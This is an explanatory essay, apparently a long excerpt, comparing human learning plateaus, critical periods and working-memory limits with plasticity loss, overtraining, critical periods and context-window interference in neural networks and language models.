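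The study was also cross-sectional and used only one kind of task. Medical Xpress (2022) quotes an outside researcher, Boustani, who pointed out that it couldn't distinguish ordinary ageing after 60 from early Alzheimer's disease. In *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence*, by contrast, a combined drift rate from many tasks rose until about 30 and then fell steadily until about 60. The long plateau may therefore apply only to some easy decisions.

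### Physical decline

Brains deteriorate with age. In *An Aging Brain Is Still Pretty Smart* (Brink, 2014), the ageing researcher Denise Park says that scans of even healthy older people show shrinkage in areas involved in learning, reasoning and memory. *Differences between Patterns of Brain Activity Associated with Semantics and Those Linked* describes substantial loss of brain tissue in normal ageing, including damage to white matter, the fibres that connect brain areas. Yet language holds up well, and older people often use both sides of the brain more than younger people do. Some researchers think this extra activity compensates for the damage.

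Ramscar and colleagues object that a physical change in the brain needn't be harmful. An adult brain could be adapting to save energy, and researchers who call its changes a decline often rely on the same test scores that are in dispute. That is a fair warning about interpreting scans, but it doesn't explain why performance declines faster in old age. At a constant rate of exposure, a person's total experience doubles between 20 and 40 but grows by only a third between 60 and 80. Unless each new memory slows people much more than the last, accumulating knowledge should slow them by less each year. In von Krause and Radev's data, response times instead increased more than three times as fast after 62 as before.

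Learning probably slows for both reasons. Accumulated knowledge can explain why people in their thirties find it harder to learn unrelated word pairs, such as "jury" and "eagle", while physical decline better explains the broad slowing in people's seventies. Park adds that knowledge can also compensate for slower thinking, and she doesn't believe that everyday performance declines with age. People also decline at very different rates.

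### Networks that stop learning

Artificial networks can become worse at learning even though nothing in them decays. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image-recognition networks on a long sequence of tasks. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. With 1,000 categories, they could make half a million pairs. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 pictures, going through the set 250 times, and then tested it on 200 new ones.

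The tasks didn't get harder on average, so falling scores would mean that the networks were learning less well. Deep networks scored up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th, they did about as well as a linear network, a much simpler system that just gives each pixel a weight, and some did worse. The researchers reset the linear network completely before every task, so it started each one with no experience.

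This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old material. In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues separated the two problems by keeping all the old pictures in the training data. They started a network on five categories and added five at a time until it had 100, comparing it at each stage with a new network trained from scratch on the same pictures. Earlier learning helped at first, but after 40 categories it hurt, and by the end the original network's accuracy was 5% lower than the new one's.

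A simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk by trial and error, with a reward for moving forwards, did worse still. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. The ground had not changed, although the robot's behaviour kept changing the experience it learned from.

Inside the networks, Dohare and colleagues found three changes that could explain the loss:

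- Many units, the small calculators that make up a network, became dormant. In a common design, a unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total only if it is above zero. If training pushes the total below zero for every picture, the output is always zero. A small change to the weights makes no difference to the answer, so the training algorithm leaves them alone.
- The weights kept growing. An adjustment of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by a tenth but a weight of 10 by only a thousandth.
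- The remaining units became more alike, so the network had fewer distinct features to build on.

Some popular training methods made the problem worse. Pulling all the weights slightly towards zero at each step often helped, and adding small random changes as well helped further. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a few of the least useful units during training. It measures each unit's usefulness by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights and keeping a running average.

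The algorithm gives the low-scoring unit new random input weights and sets its output weights to zero, so the change doesn't immediately disturb the network's answers. It then protects the unit for a while, since a new unit isn't useful yet and would otherwise be the next one replaced. In the experiment with 100 categories, the algorithm replaced about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates, and the network lost no plasticity. After 5,000 tasks in the experiment with pairs of categories, the network was still learning well.

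This is strong evidence that standard training methods, not neural networks as such, cause loss of plasticity. It also suggests a cause of ageing that neither side of the human debate proposed. Training itself damages part of the machinery Dohare's networks use to learn, whereas Ramscar's simulated older adults still learn by the same rule but have more to unlearn.

The experiments used small networks, and larger ones lost plasticity more slowly. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on several languages, then tested how well they could learn Vietnamese. Models of every size eventually got worse at learning it. Larger models took longer to decline, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. If the delay grew with the square root of size, for example, a model 100 times larger would take only 10 times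 as long to decline.

That could matter for very large models, because developers usually increase the amount of training text along with model size. If the text grows in proportion to size and the delay doesn't, a large enough model will start to lose plasticity before its training ends. The largest model in the study was tiny by current standards, so the exact trend isn't reliable. But the loss also appeared when the mixture of languages stayed constant, which means abrupt changes of task aren't the only cause.

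### When more training makes a model fragile

Developers pretrain a language model on a huge amount of general text and then fine-tune it, for example to follow instructions. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, saved at different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always helped. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of that skill than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Overall it performed no better than one pretrained on 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

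They traced it to the models' growing fragility. In one experiment, they pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to the weights of each. The noise did more damage to the models that had trained longer. Random noise contains nothing to learn that could conflict with earlier training, so the weights themselves had become more sensitive to change.

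A simple network from their theoretical analysis shows how extra knowledge can do this. It learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weakest last. Learning a pattern of strength σ removes σ² of error, but it also gives later noise something more to disrupt, which adds kσ of error. The number k depends on the amount of noise. If k is 3, the effects are:

| Strength of pattern (σ) | Error that learning removes (σ²) | Error that noise adds (3σ) | Net change in error |
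|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 24 | −40 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | −4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | +2 |

With the noise, the network should learn only the first two patterns. Without it, all four would be worth learning, just as OLMo-1B kept improving until someone tried to modify it.

Fine-tuning with smaller adjustments reduces the damage, but the model may then learn less of the new task. This is the stability–plasticity dilemma again, and the tradeoff gets worse the longer pretraining lasts. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examines the role of adjustment size.

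It isn't clear how many models have this problem. Springer and colleagues didn't find it in a version of OLMo with 7 billion weights, trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that model had received only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for the smaller one. Llama-3-8B, a widely used model, received almost 1,900. If the problem depends on this ratio, some models in ordinary use could be close to the point where more pretraining makes them worse to build on.

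### What a reset can and cannot restore

A machine learner doesn't age physically as a brain does, because its weights don't shrink or lose their connections and can outlast the hardware. A standard network also does the same number of calculations for each token however much it has learned, so accumulated knowledge needn't make it slower. But new associations can interfere with old ones, because networks learn by correcting errors, much as Ramscar's simulation did.

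Most language models in use have stopped losing plasticity because their weights no longer change. When developers have a lot of new data, they usually discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together, according to Dohare and colleagues. This gets rid of the dormant units and oversized weights, and no person can do anything similar. But it can cost millions of dollars each time and, like replay, it requires the old data. The new network also has to train for even longer than the old one did, and it may lose plasticity during that training.

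Resetting a few units at a time takes much less computation and keeps most of what the network has learned. It worked in Dohare and colleagues' experiments, but they considered a systematic study on large language models too expensive. The method only helps the network keep learning, so it can still forget old skills.

Overtraining has a simpler remedy, which is to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. Developers who want to fine-tune OLMo-1B can start from the copy trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, but they then lose whatever the model learned from the next 700 billion.

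## Why early learning has lasting advantages

People can't return their brains to an earlier state, as developers can with a saved copy of a network, so what people learn first may limit what they can learn later. A critical period is a stretch of development in which experience has effects that later experience cannot match. The clearest examples involve the senses. If surgeons remove a baby's cataract too late, for instance, the eye may never see sharply.

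Wilder Penfield and Lamar Roberts applied the idea of a critical period to language in 1959. According to *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition*, Eric Lenneberg argued in 1967 that people have to acquire language between age two and puberty. If something similar is true of other skills, some adults fall short because they started too late, and better training would not fully make up for a late start.

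### When grammar learning slows

It is hard to measure how the ability to learn a language changes with age. Adults learn faster than children in the first few months, so short experiments miss children's later advantage. Comparing people who learned a language long ago can also mislead. For example, if the ability to learn collapsed at 15 and mastering a language took ten years, everyone who started after the age of 5 would fall short, even though nobody's ability had changed before 15.

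In *A critical period for second language acquisition*, Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018) set out to separate the effects of current age, starting age and years of experience. They needed several hundred thousand people, so they wrote a ten-minute online grammar quiz that guessed each person's native language and dialect of English. People shared it more than 300,000 times on Facebook, and the final sample was 669,498 people. The analysis used 95 questions on which native speakers of 13 English dialects largely agreed.

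The researchers modelled a person's knowledge of grammar, g, as:

g = 1 − e^(−L)

The model calculates how much English a person has learned by multiplying each year's learning rate by a factor that adjusts for how much English the person encounters, then adding up the years. The learning rate can change with age. In the best-fitting version, it stayed constant until age 17.4 and then declined. This version explained 89% of the variation in the groups' scores, compared with 66% for a version in which the rate never changed.

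Some invented rates show what this means for people who start at different ages. Suppose r is 0.3 a year until 17.4 and 0.05 a year afterwards, and everyone gets 30 years of full exposure:

| Age at start | Years at the full rate | Grammar learned after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.4 | 99.7% |
| 5 | 12.4 | 99.0% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 96.5% |
| 15 | 2.4 | 87.8% |
| 20 | 0 | 77.7% |

Starting at 5 instead of at birth makes little difference, because the learner still has time to master almost everything before the learning rate falls. Similarly, in the real data, immersed learners who started by the age of 10 to 12 eventually did about as well as people who had grown up bilingual, and later starters did progressively worse. But even people who started in their late twenties eventually outscored native speakers aged about seven.

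Chen and Hartshorne (2021), in *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects*, repeated the analysis with 1,131,401 people. They accounted for the difficulty of each question and used a more flexible curve that could fit either a gradual or a sudden decline. Their estimates of the age at which the decline starts ranged from 17.9 to 18.3, with margins of error spanning about 17 to 19.4.

The more serious challenge is that different kinds of learner may have different curves. In *Critical Period Claim Revisited*, van der Slik, Schepens and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the original data separately for each group. A continuous decline fitted better than a sharp break for monolinguals, bilinguals and early immersion learners. They found a sharp break only for people who learned without immersion, at age 18.6, and for late immersion learners, at 19.0. They suggest that schooling explains these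 breaks, which is plausible because many people stop taking English classes at about that age. If a change in the brain at 17.4 caused the drop, the drop should have appeared in every group.

The University of Groningen's *No critical period for learning grammar* (2016) describes brainwave recordings that also showed a gradual decline in the ability to pick up a second language. The psycholinguist Elissa Newport, quoted in Science News Explores' *Your window to learn new languages may still be open*, pointed out another gap in the quiz, which tested nobody under seven.

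### Brains, first languages and schools

The first of three main explanations for the decline is that the brain matures. It removes many little-used connections during childhood and adolescence, for example, which could reduce its plasticity. Hartshorne and colleagues argue that the decline comes too late to be caused by changes in early childhood or at puberty, but the brain keeps developing into early adulthood.

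The second explanation is interference from the first language. In *Linguistic dissimilarity increases age-related decline in adult language learning*, Schepens, van Hout and van der Slik studied the Dutch exam results of about 56,000 immigrants who arrived in the Netherlands aged 18 to 50. Beyond an arrival age of about 25, scores fell as age of arrival rose, and they fell more steeply for people whose first language was less like Dutch. A German speaker and a Turkish speaker who both arrive at 45 have brains of the same age, so brain ageing alone doesn't explain why age should hold the Turkish speaker back more.

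The third explanation is that people's circumstances change. Tenenbaum told MIT News, in *Cognitive scientists define critical period for learning language*, that people in many societies leave home at around 18 and start full-time work or specialised study. *It's input that matters most, not age* emphasises how much people use each language. Italians who had emigrated at six still had foreign accents as adults, and the strength of the accent depended on how often they spoke Italian.

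Circumstances can't be the whole explanation, however. *Is there a critical period for L1 but not L2?* (L1 and L2 are a person's first and second languages) describes experiments in which young children learned the patterns of miniature languages quite differently from adults, even though both received exactly the same input. But the adults had older brains and also knew more of their first language, so the experiments don't show which of the two caused the difference.

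Deaf people who had little access to any language in early childhood are a better test of maturation, because they have no earlier language to interfere. Late learners of a first language show strong effects of age. Mayberry and Kluender (2017) argue in *Rethinking the critical period* that these effects differ from those in second-language learning, and that a first language develops through an interaction between the growing brain and early experience. *Is there a critical period for L1 but not L2?* replies that the contrast shows only that an early first language helps with later ones. Age could still have a smaller effect on learning a second language.

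### Networks that start with blurred pictures

Artificial networks let researchers study the effects of early experience without any maturation. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) imitated a cataract in image-recognition networks by shrinking each training picture from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and then enlarging it again, which destroyed the fine detail. They then trained each network on sharp pictures for another 160 epochs, or passes through the training set, so every network saw the same number of sharp pictures however long the blur had lasted.

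Networks trained on blurred pictures recovered if the blur ended early enough. If it lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, their final error rate was up to three times that of a network that had never seen blurred pictures. A 40-epoch blur did the most damage when it began at around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none when it began much later.

Networks that began with upside-down pictures or shuffled category labels, by contrast, soon caught up. Even pictures of random noise did less damage than blurred ones. According to Achille and colleagues, a network learns nothing about real pictures from noise, but training on blurred pictures leads it to ignore fine detail.

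They also measured how much the network relied on each weight, using Fisher information. If a weight's Fisher information is F, changing the weight by a small amount d changes the network's predictions roughly in proportion to F·d². In a network trained on sharp pictures, the most important weights were in the middle layers, which handle details of intermediate size. In a network trained for a long time on blurred pictures, the most important weights were in the top layer, and they stayed there when the pictures became sharp.

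*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) demonstrates this effect in networks that only multiply and add. Their units have no threshold below which they output zero, so the effect doesn't depend on dormant units, which partly explain why Dohare's networks stopped learning after long training. The paper relates the effect to the number of layers and to competition between sources of information.

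Suppose a network multiplies the signal from each eye by three weights in a row. The effect of changing one weight then depends on the product of the other two. If all three are 0.1, training changes each weight a hundredth (0.1 × 0.1) as fast as it would change a single weight with the same error. Once all three have grown to 1, each changes as fast as that single weight would.

Suppose a small network takes input from two eyes, and one eye is covered at the start of training. The weights on the path from the open eye grow until that path corrects most of the errors. When the cover comes off, the path from the covered eye has few errors left to learn from, and its small weights make it learn slowly. It could eventually catch up, but training may end first. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports a similar result in larger networks with two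 inputs. After one input had been blurred for long enough, the researchers could no longer recover that input's information from the network.

### Language models that learn English late

In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024), Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues tested whether a language model that starts learning English late ends up worse at it. They trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa models, each with fewer than 140 million weights, on English and either German or Finnish. The training data had 600 million tokens of each language, and the models went through each set six times. Some models alternated between the two languages from the beginning, while others finished training on German or Finnish before starting English.

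The late starters did slightly better at English than the models that learned both languages together. With training increased to 48 passes per language, the two groups did about equally well, and neither result looks like a human critical period.

The late starters also forgot almost all of their first language. Adult emigrants rarely do this, but children can. Constantinescu and colleagues cite a study of Koreans adopted in France who no longer recognised Korean, though some had lived in Korea for up to eight years.

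The researchers then reduced the models' plasticity on purpose. After the first language, they added a penalty for changing each weight, proportional to:

λ·F·(w − w*)²

Here w* is the weight's value at the end of first-language training, w is its current value, F is its Fisher information and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The weights that mattered most for the first language therefore became the hardest to change. With this penalty, the models showed both human patterns. They kept much of their first language and learned English less well, and extra training barely improved their English.

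This is good evidence that a loss of plasticity can produce both effects. It doesn't show that human brains lose a similar amount, because the researchers chose λ so that the models ended up about equally good at both languages.

They also tried ten human languages and the programming language Java as the models' first language. Without the penalty, similarity to English made no clear difference to the models' English grammar, and Java prepared them better than most of the human languages. With the penalty, similarity seemed to matter more. Maturation and interference may therefore work together in people, with a first language making a later one harder to learn mainly once the brain has become less plastic.

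### How both results can hold

The two sets of experiments differ most in what the networks learned first. Blurred pictures lack the fine detail that the later task requires, whereas German text contains words, clauses and other structure that also helps with English. Turning pictures upside down is more like changing the language, and Achille's networks recovered from that. So the same kind of network can have a critical period for one change but not for another.

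Deaf children without access to a language miss a foundation for all later language learning, while a child who grows up speaking Finnish has already learned a great deal about how languages work. This is only a partial parallel to the networks, because random noise harmed them less than blur did.

The training methods may also have contributed. Engineers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights as training goes on. Constantinescu and colleagues went back to large adjustments when training on English began, which may have restored some plasticity. But this can't account for the whole difference, since Achille and colleagues found critical periods even when they kept the size of the adjustments constant.

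The language models may have had enough spare capacity to learn English without becoming less adaptable. They may also have learned their languages too poorly for a fair comparison with people. On a test of English grammar, the GPT-2 models scored about 75%, while people agree with the test's answers 89% of the time.

### Do limits help beginners?

In 1990 Newport proposed the "less is more" hypothesis, that children learn languages well partly because they can take in so little at once. Suppose a new word has three parts and the scene it describes has three features. There are seven ways to choose one or more of the parts and seven ways to choose one or more of the features, so a learner who notices everything has 49 possible pairings of sound and meaning to consider. A child who notices only one part and one feature has just one. That pairing will often be wrong, but correct pairings should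 recur more consistently than wrong ones.

In 1993, Jeffrey Elman reported support for a similar idea, which he called "starting small". He trained a network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language with some of the complexity of English, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". The network failed when he trained it on the full language from the start, but succeeded when he began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. It also succeeded on the full language when he wiped its memory after every three or four words at first, and then less often.

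In 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut failed to replicate the advantage of starting small. Their networks learned similar languages well from the full range of sentences. When the researchers made the languages more like English, by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs, starting small made learning worse. This is strong evidence that a network doesn't need a limited memory to learn grammar, although it doesn't rule out that children benefit from one.

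Evidence from people also counts against the idea that a growing memory makes languages harder to learn. If it did, the ability to learn grammar should fall as working memory improves during childhood. Hartshorne and colleagues found no such fall before late adolescence, and concluded that changes in working memory can't explain the critical period.

A more encouraging result came in 2025, when Masato Mita, Ryo Yoshida and Yohei Oseki trained a language model whose memory for earlier words was short at first and grew during training. It did better on grammar tests than models with an unrestricted memory or a permanently short one. Starting with a short memory may therefore help some models, but the benefit seems to depend on the network and the data.

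### Is maturation the whole cause?

Achille's networks had no biological timetable, yet poor data early in training lastingly reduced their performance. Researchers therefore can't infer maturation just from the existence of a critical period. Constantinescu's results count against the claim that learning a first language inevitably makes any learner worse at a second. They are consistent with maturation playing a role in people, but don't prove that it does.

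For human grammar, maturation is probably part of the cause, but it doesn't easily explain why age matters more for people whose first language is further from Dutch, or why the sharp breaks in the English data appeared only in some groups. Adults who start a language late may therefore benefit from more immersion or better teaching, even if they never fully catch up.

Machines can have critical periods too, but their developers have more control over early learning. Developers can choose the data a network is trained on first and, if those data turn out to be poor, train a new network from scratch.

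## How far memory holds experts back

People can hold only a few new things in mind at once, however early they start learning a skill. Experts seem to escape this limit in their own fields. A chess master can look at a position for five seconds and then put most of the pieces back from memory. Psychologists have worked out in some detail how people do this, and language models have a similar problem.

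### Seven items or four

Most people can repeat back about seven unrelated digits. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) made this figure famous and argued that people can remember more by recoding what they hear into chunks. Miller suspected that the match between this limit and other sevens, such as the seven seas and the seven deadly sins, was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

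The psychologist Nelson Cowan later put the limit at about four chunks. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* illustrates this with the digits 911 007 101 123. These twelve digits are only four chunks for someone who recognises each group, such as 911 as the American emergency number or 007 as James Bond. The article adds that the limit varies with the material. People can recall around eight digits or six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes.

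The estimates of seven and four items are compatible because they describe different conditions. People reach seven when they can group the items and repeat them silently. According to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*, the figure falls to between three and five when researchers minimise grouping and help from long-term memory. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (2026) describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan prevented silent repetition. People then recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a pair of words they had already learned together, so they recalled twice as many words with pairs.

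### What a chess master sees

Chess provides the classic evidence for chunks. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed positions to a master, a strong club player and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions on an empty board. In positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had with real positions.

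The master's working memory was apparently no bigger than the beginner's. Chase and Simon proposed that working memory held labels for familiar patterns, and that long-term memory supplied the pieces in each pattern. A player with room for five labels, each standing for four or five pieces, can rebuild 20 to 25 pieces. The players' timing supported this, since they tended to put down a few related pieces in quick succession, then pause for two seconds or more before the next few.

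The sample was only three players, but the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had already found a similar difference between masters and weaker players. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* later corrected one detail by showing that stronger players keep a small advantage even on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.

De Groot also found that masters consider no more moves than weaker players do, but they think of better ones to begin with. A larger working memory isn't what separates masters from club players, though it might still help a master calculate.

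### The student who remembered 80 digits

William Chase then worked with Anders Ericsson to test whether practice could increase memory span. Their volunteer was Steve Faloon, whom the research papers call S.F. In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, Ericsson remembers him as a typical undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) describes the training. An experimenter read out random digits, one per second, and S.F. tried to repeat them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he succeeded and one digit shorter if he failed. He practised for about an hour a day, two to five days a week, for just over two years.

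At first S.F. repeated the digits to himself, as most people do. On the fourth day he explained that he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his span jumped, and he reported a new method. He was a good long-distance runner, and he had started to hear the digits as running times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile at the time. He later added ages and dates for digits that couldn't be times. For instance, 896 became a very old man, aged 89.6. After more than 250 hours of practice, his span had risen from 7 digits to about 80.

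Once Chase and Ericsson understood the code, they tested whether he needed it. They wrote lists that contained no running times, and his average span fell from about 16 digits to 13. With lists made up entirely of running times, it rose from about 15 to almost 20.

The code alone was not enough, because 20 running times are also too many to hold in mind, so S.F. arranged them in a hierarchy. He usually put three or four digits in a group and never more than four groups in a cluster. With four digits to a group, four groups to a cluster and four clusters, a person can recall 64 digits without keeping track of more than four things at any level.

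Most of the digits were in long-term memory. When S.F. had to recite the alphabet for 20 seconds before answering, he lost little except the last group. In the early weeks he could remember almost nothing after a session, but by the end of training he could recall over 90% of the digits he had heard. But he still needed working memory to code each group. When a second experimenter read out a letter after each group and S.F. had to repeat it, his span fell by 35%.

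After their subject had practiced recalling digits for three months, Chase and Ericsson tested him with consonants. His span was about six, which is normal, so his skill with numbers hadn't transferred even to letters. The level he took for his limit on the fourth day was a plateau, which ended when he changed his method. His capacity for unfamiliar material looks much more like an asymptote, since months of practice didn't raise it.

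Chase and Ericsson later proposed that experts in general use long-term memory as if it were working memory, linking what they have just heard or seen to knowledge they already have so that they can retrieve it quickly. *Representational Tenets for Memory Athletics* (Schmidt, Larue and colleagues, 2023) describes one of Chase and Ericsson's later cases, a waiter who divided customers into groups of no more than four and then organised their orders by type of food. This let him remember many orders despite constant distractions.

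If this is right, working memory holds experts back mostly when they can't use familiar patterns. Klein's economists could think through only about three causes of change in Poland. They had no familiar patterns to use because no country had gone through quite the same transition before. Working memory also makes expertise slow to acquire, since someone who doesn't yet know the patterns can hold only three or four separate items in mind at a time.

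### Decay and interference

Experts who rely on long-term memory might stop improving because they forget as fast as they learn. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was puzzled that trainee doctors' scores on a standard test rise a lot in the first year but hardly at all by the fourth or fifth, even though the doctors still have plenty to learn.

Alexander's first explanation is that memories decay. Suppose a doctor sees five diseases about once a week, another five once a month and another five once a year. If she forgets anything she hasn't seen for a month or so, she will always know about ten diseases, however long she practises. A doctor with a better memory might know all fifteen.

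The same idea works with a steady rate of forgetting. If someone learns L facts a day and forgets a fraction f of what they know each day, their knowledge levels off at:

L / f

A person who learns five new facts a day and forgets 0.1% of what they know each day levels off at 5,000 facts, because at that point they also forget five a day. They get halfway there in less than two years and 97% of the way in ten. Their learning curve flattens even though they never stop learning and have plenty of room in memory.

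But Alexander points out that people usually remember something for longer each time they review it, so f should fall and their knowledge should keep growing. His second explanation is therefore interference, in which similar memories become hard to tell apart. An acquaintance of his could learn only 20 Spanish words a day, but could also learn 20 Chinese words on the same day. Alexander admits that this is almost the only evidence for such a daily limit.

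Laboratory research supports interference more clearly than decay as a cause of forgetting. In 1924 John Jenkins and Karl Dallenbach had two students learn nonsense syllables. The students remembered more after several hours asleep than after the same number of hours awake. If memories just faded with time, sleeping should have made no difference, although sleep may also strengthen memories. In 1957 Benton Underwood compared many experiments on learning lists. People who had learned no earlier lists forgot roughly a quarter of a new one within a day, while people who had already learned many forgot roughly three quarters.

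Gains in memory can also fade without use. In a 1925 experiment that Chase and Ericsson cite, kindergarten children raised their average digit span from 4.3 to 6.4 with 78 days of practice and lost the gain within five months. But forgetting can level off. In 1984 Harry Bahrick reported tests of several hundred people who had studied Spanish at school. They forgot a lot in the first few years, then very little more for decades, though most had hardly used the language.

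Some material that seems forgotten is only hard to recall. After one session about six months into his training, S.F. recalled around 80% of the digits in a few minutes. Chase and Ericsson asked him to keep trying, and within about an hour he had recalled all but one of the missing sequences.

S.F.'s improvement is also a problem for the idea that similarity sets a fixed limit on memory. Lists of random digits are very similar to one another, yet his memory for them kept improving over two years. He coded the digits as things like world-record times and old men's ages, which are much easier to tell apart.

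Alexander wonders whether memory tricks like this work, or whether the images eventually get mixed up as well. Memory competitions give fairly clear evidence that they work. Schmidt and colleagues explain that competitors memorise a pack of cards by giving each card a person, an action and an object, combining three cards into one scene, and placing the scenes along a familiar route. The record holder memorised a whole pack this way in 12.74 seconds. The images can still interfere with each other. Nelson Dellis, a champion who helped write the paper, imagines Kobe Bryant dribbling and Shaquille O'Neal dunking, because he might confuse the two basketball players if both were shooting.

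Decay and interference probably explain part of why factual knowledge levels off, but they are less convincing explanations for plateaus in other skills. A two-fingered typist uses every common key daily and so has little chance to forget where the keys are. Old habits may interfere with learning to touch-type, but neither process explains why typing with two fingers stops getting faster.

### Why a bigger window is not enough

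Sotala argues that adding RAM to a computer simulating a human brain would not enlarge the simulated person's working memory. Sotala cites Unsworth and Engle (2007), who suggested that people's working memories differ partly because some people are better at separating relevant from irrelevant information.

Language models allow a partial test of this idea, since a model can keep a long text in its context window without losing a word. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a patient whose blood pressure is 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 on leaving. The model has to report the latest reading. In the full test, the model read a mixed sequence of updates to as many as 46 categories, with up to 400 values for each, and had to give the last value in every category.

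Each doubling of the number of values reduced accuracy by about the same amount. The models' wrong answers were mostly old values. Larger models did better, but models with longer context windows did not, and telling models to ignore old values barely helped.

*Instruction Capacity* (2026) found that Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two categories to below 5% with 46, even in a version where the text stayed the same length, so length wasn't the main cause. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that interference reduced how much 10 of the 11 models tested could recall from their context windows, and roughly halved it for the typical model.

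Wang and Sun contrast their results with research on people, who make more mistakes as old values build up, but only up to a point. People seem able to drop an outdated value before storing a new one. But those experiments used much smaller tasks. Nobody could keep 46 current values in working memory without writing them down, so the comparison doesn't show that people would do better on the full test.

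In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) asked 39 models for both the first and last values in each category. With 300 values per category, the models got 25% of the first values right on average but only 3% of the last ones. People usually show the opposite pattern, with new material disrupting old material more than the reverse. A model's size predicted how well it remembered first values but not last ones, which conflicts with Wang and Sun's finding.

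Individual models varied widely around the averages. OpenAI's o1 had one of the highest scores for first values but came 35th for last values. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 for first values and 170 for last values, out of a maximum of about 188. Claude's result is the best evidence that language models can avoid severe interference. Newer models have come out since the study.

The N-back task tests working memory by showing a person or model one letter at a time and asking whether it matches the letter N places earlier. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) gave this task to 15 open models with between 70 million and 14 billion weights. Like people, the models did worse as N increased and often mistook near misses for matches. When N was two, the typical model wrongly accepted 79% of letters that matched the letter one or three places back, compared with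 4% of other wrong letters.

The models still had all the letters in their context windows and could usually find the right one. A language model uses earlier text through attention, which controls how much each earlier item contributes to the next step. On 84% to 93% of the matches that the typical model missed, depending on N, its attention had found the correct letter, but information about other letters then led to the wrong decision.

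Gong tested this explanation by partly erasing the identity of every earlier letter except the correct one. Performance improved in 42 of 43 comparisons, and the largest model did better at three-back than it normally did at two-back. Focusing the models' attention more sharply made very little difference.

This fits Unsworth and Engle's suggestion well, since the models had enough space but were bad at ignoring irrelevant letters. It doesn't give engineers an immediate remedy, because Gong had to know the correct letter to erase the others. The models were also fairly small, and they had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

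Some researchers want to reduce interference inside the model. *Learning to Forget* (2026), for example, proposes a sleep-inspired way of consolidating memories. A simpler approach is to have a model that can write and run programs store each patient's latest reading in a table, overwriting the old one. Like S.F., the model would still have its basic limit, but this would no longer matter for that task.

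### How much fits in the weights

Whatever a model knows without looking it up has to be in its weights. Allen-Zhu (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on simple facts, such as the capital of the United States, and found that the models could store about two bits per weight. A model with seven billion weights could therefore store about 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu estimates that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

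*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reached a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight, by separating what models had memorised about particular examples from the general patterns they had learned. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats two to four bits as the plausible range. Even at two bits per weight, the seven-billion-weight model holds as much information as a person could type in 44 years without a break, at Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits per second.

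Engineers can raise this limit by adding weights, as Bostrom pointed out about digital minds. But a model needs a lot of repetition to fill the space it has. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), models reach two bits per weight when each fact appears 1,000 times in training, but only one bit when it appears 100 times. S.F., by contrast, could remember a running time after hearing the digits once. Machines may therefore have plenty of room for common knowledge and still be poor at learning facts that appear only a few times.

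Reaching a memory limit can also have benefits. *How much do language models memorize?* found that models memorised their training examples until they had no capacity left. They then memorised less about particular examples and began to generalise.

### The frozen novice

A typical language model's weights stay fixed in use, so many agents (models that carry out long tasks using tools) keep notes. When a note looks relevant to a later task, a search program copies it into the context window. In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) compare this to writing lessons in a diary, which help only when the writer looks them up. Such an agent may keep improving with its notes, but without them it performs exactly as it did on its first day. Xu and colleagues call this the frozen novice problem.

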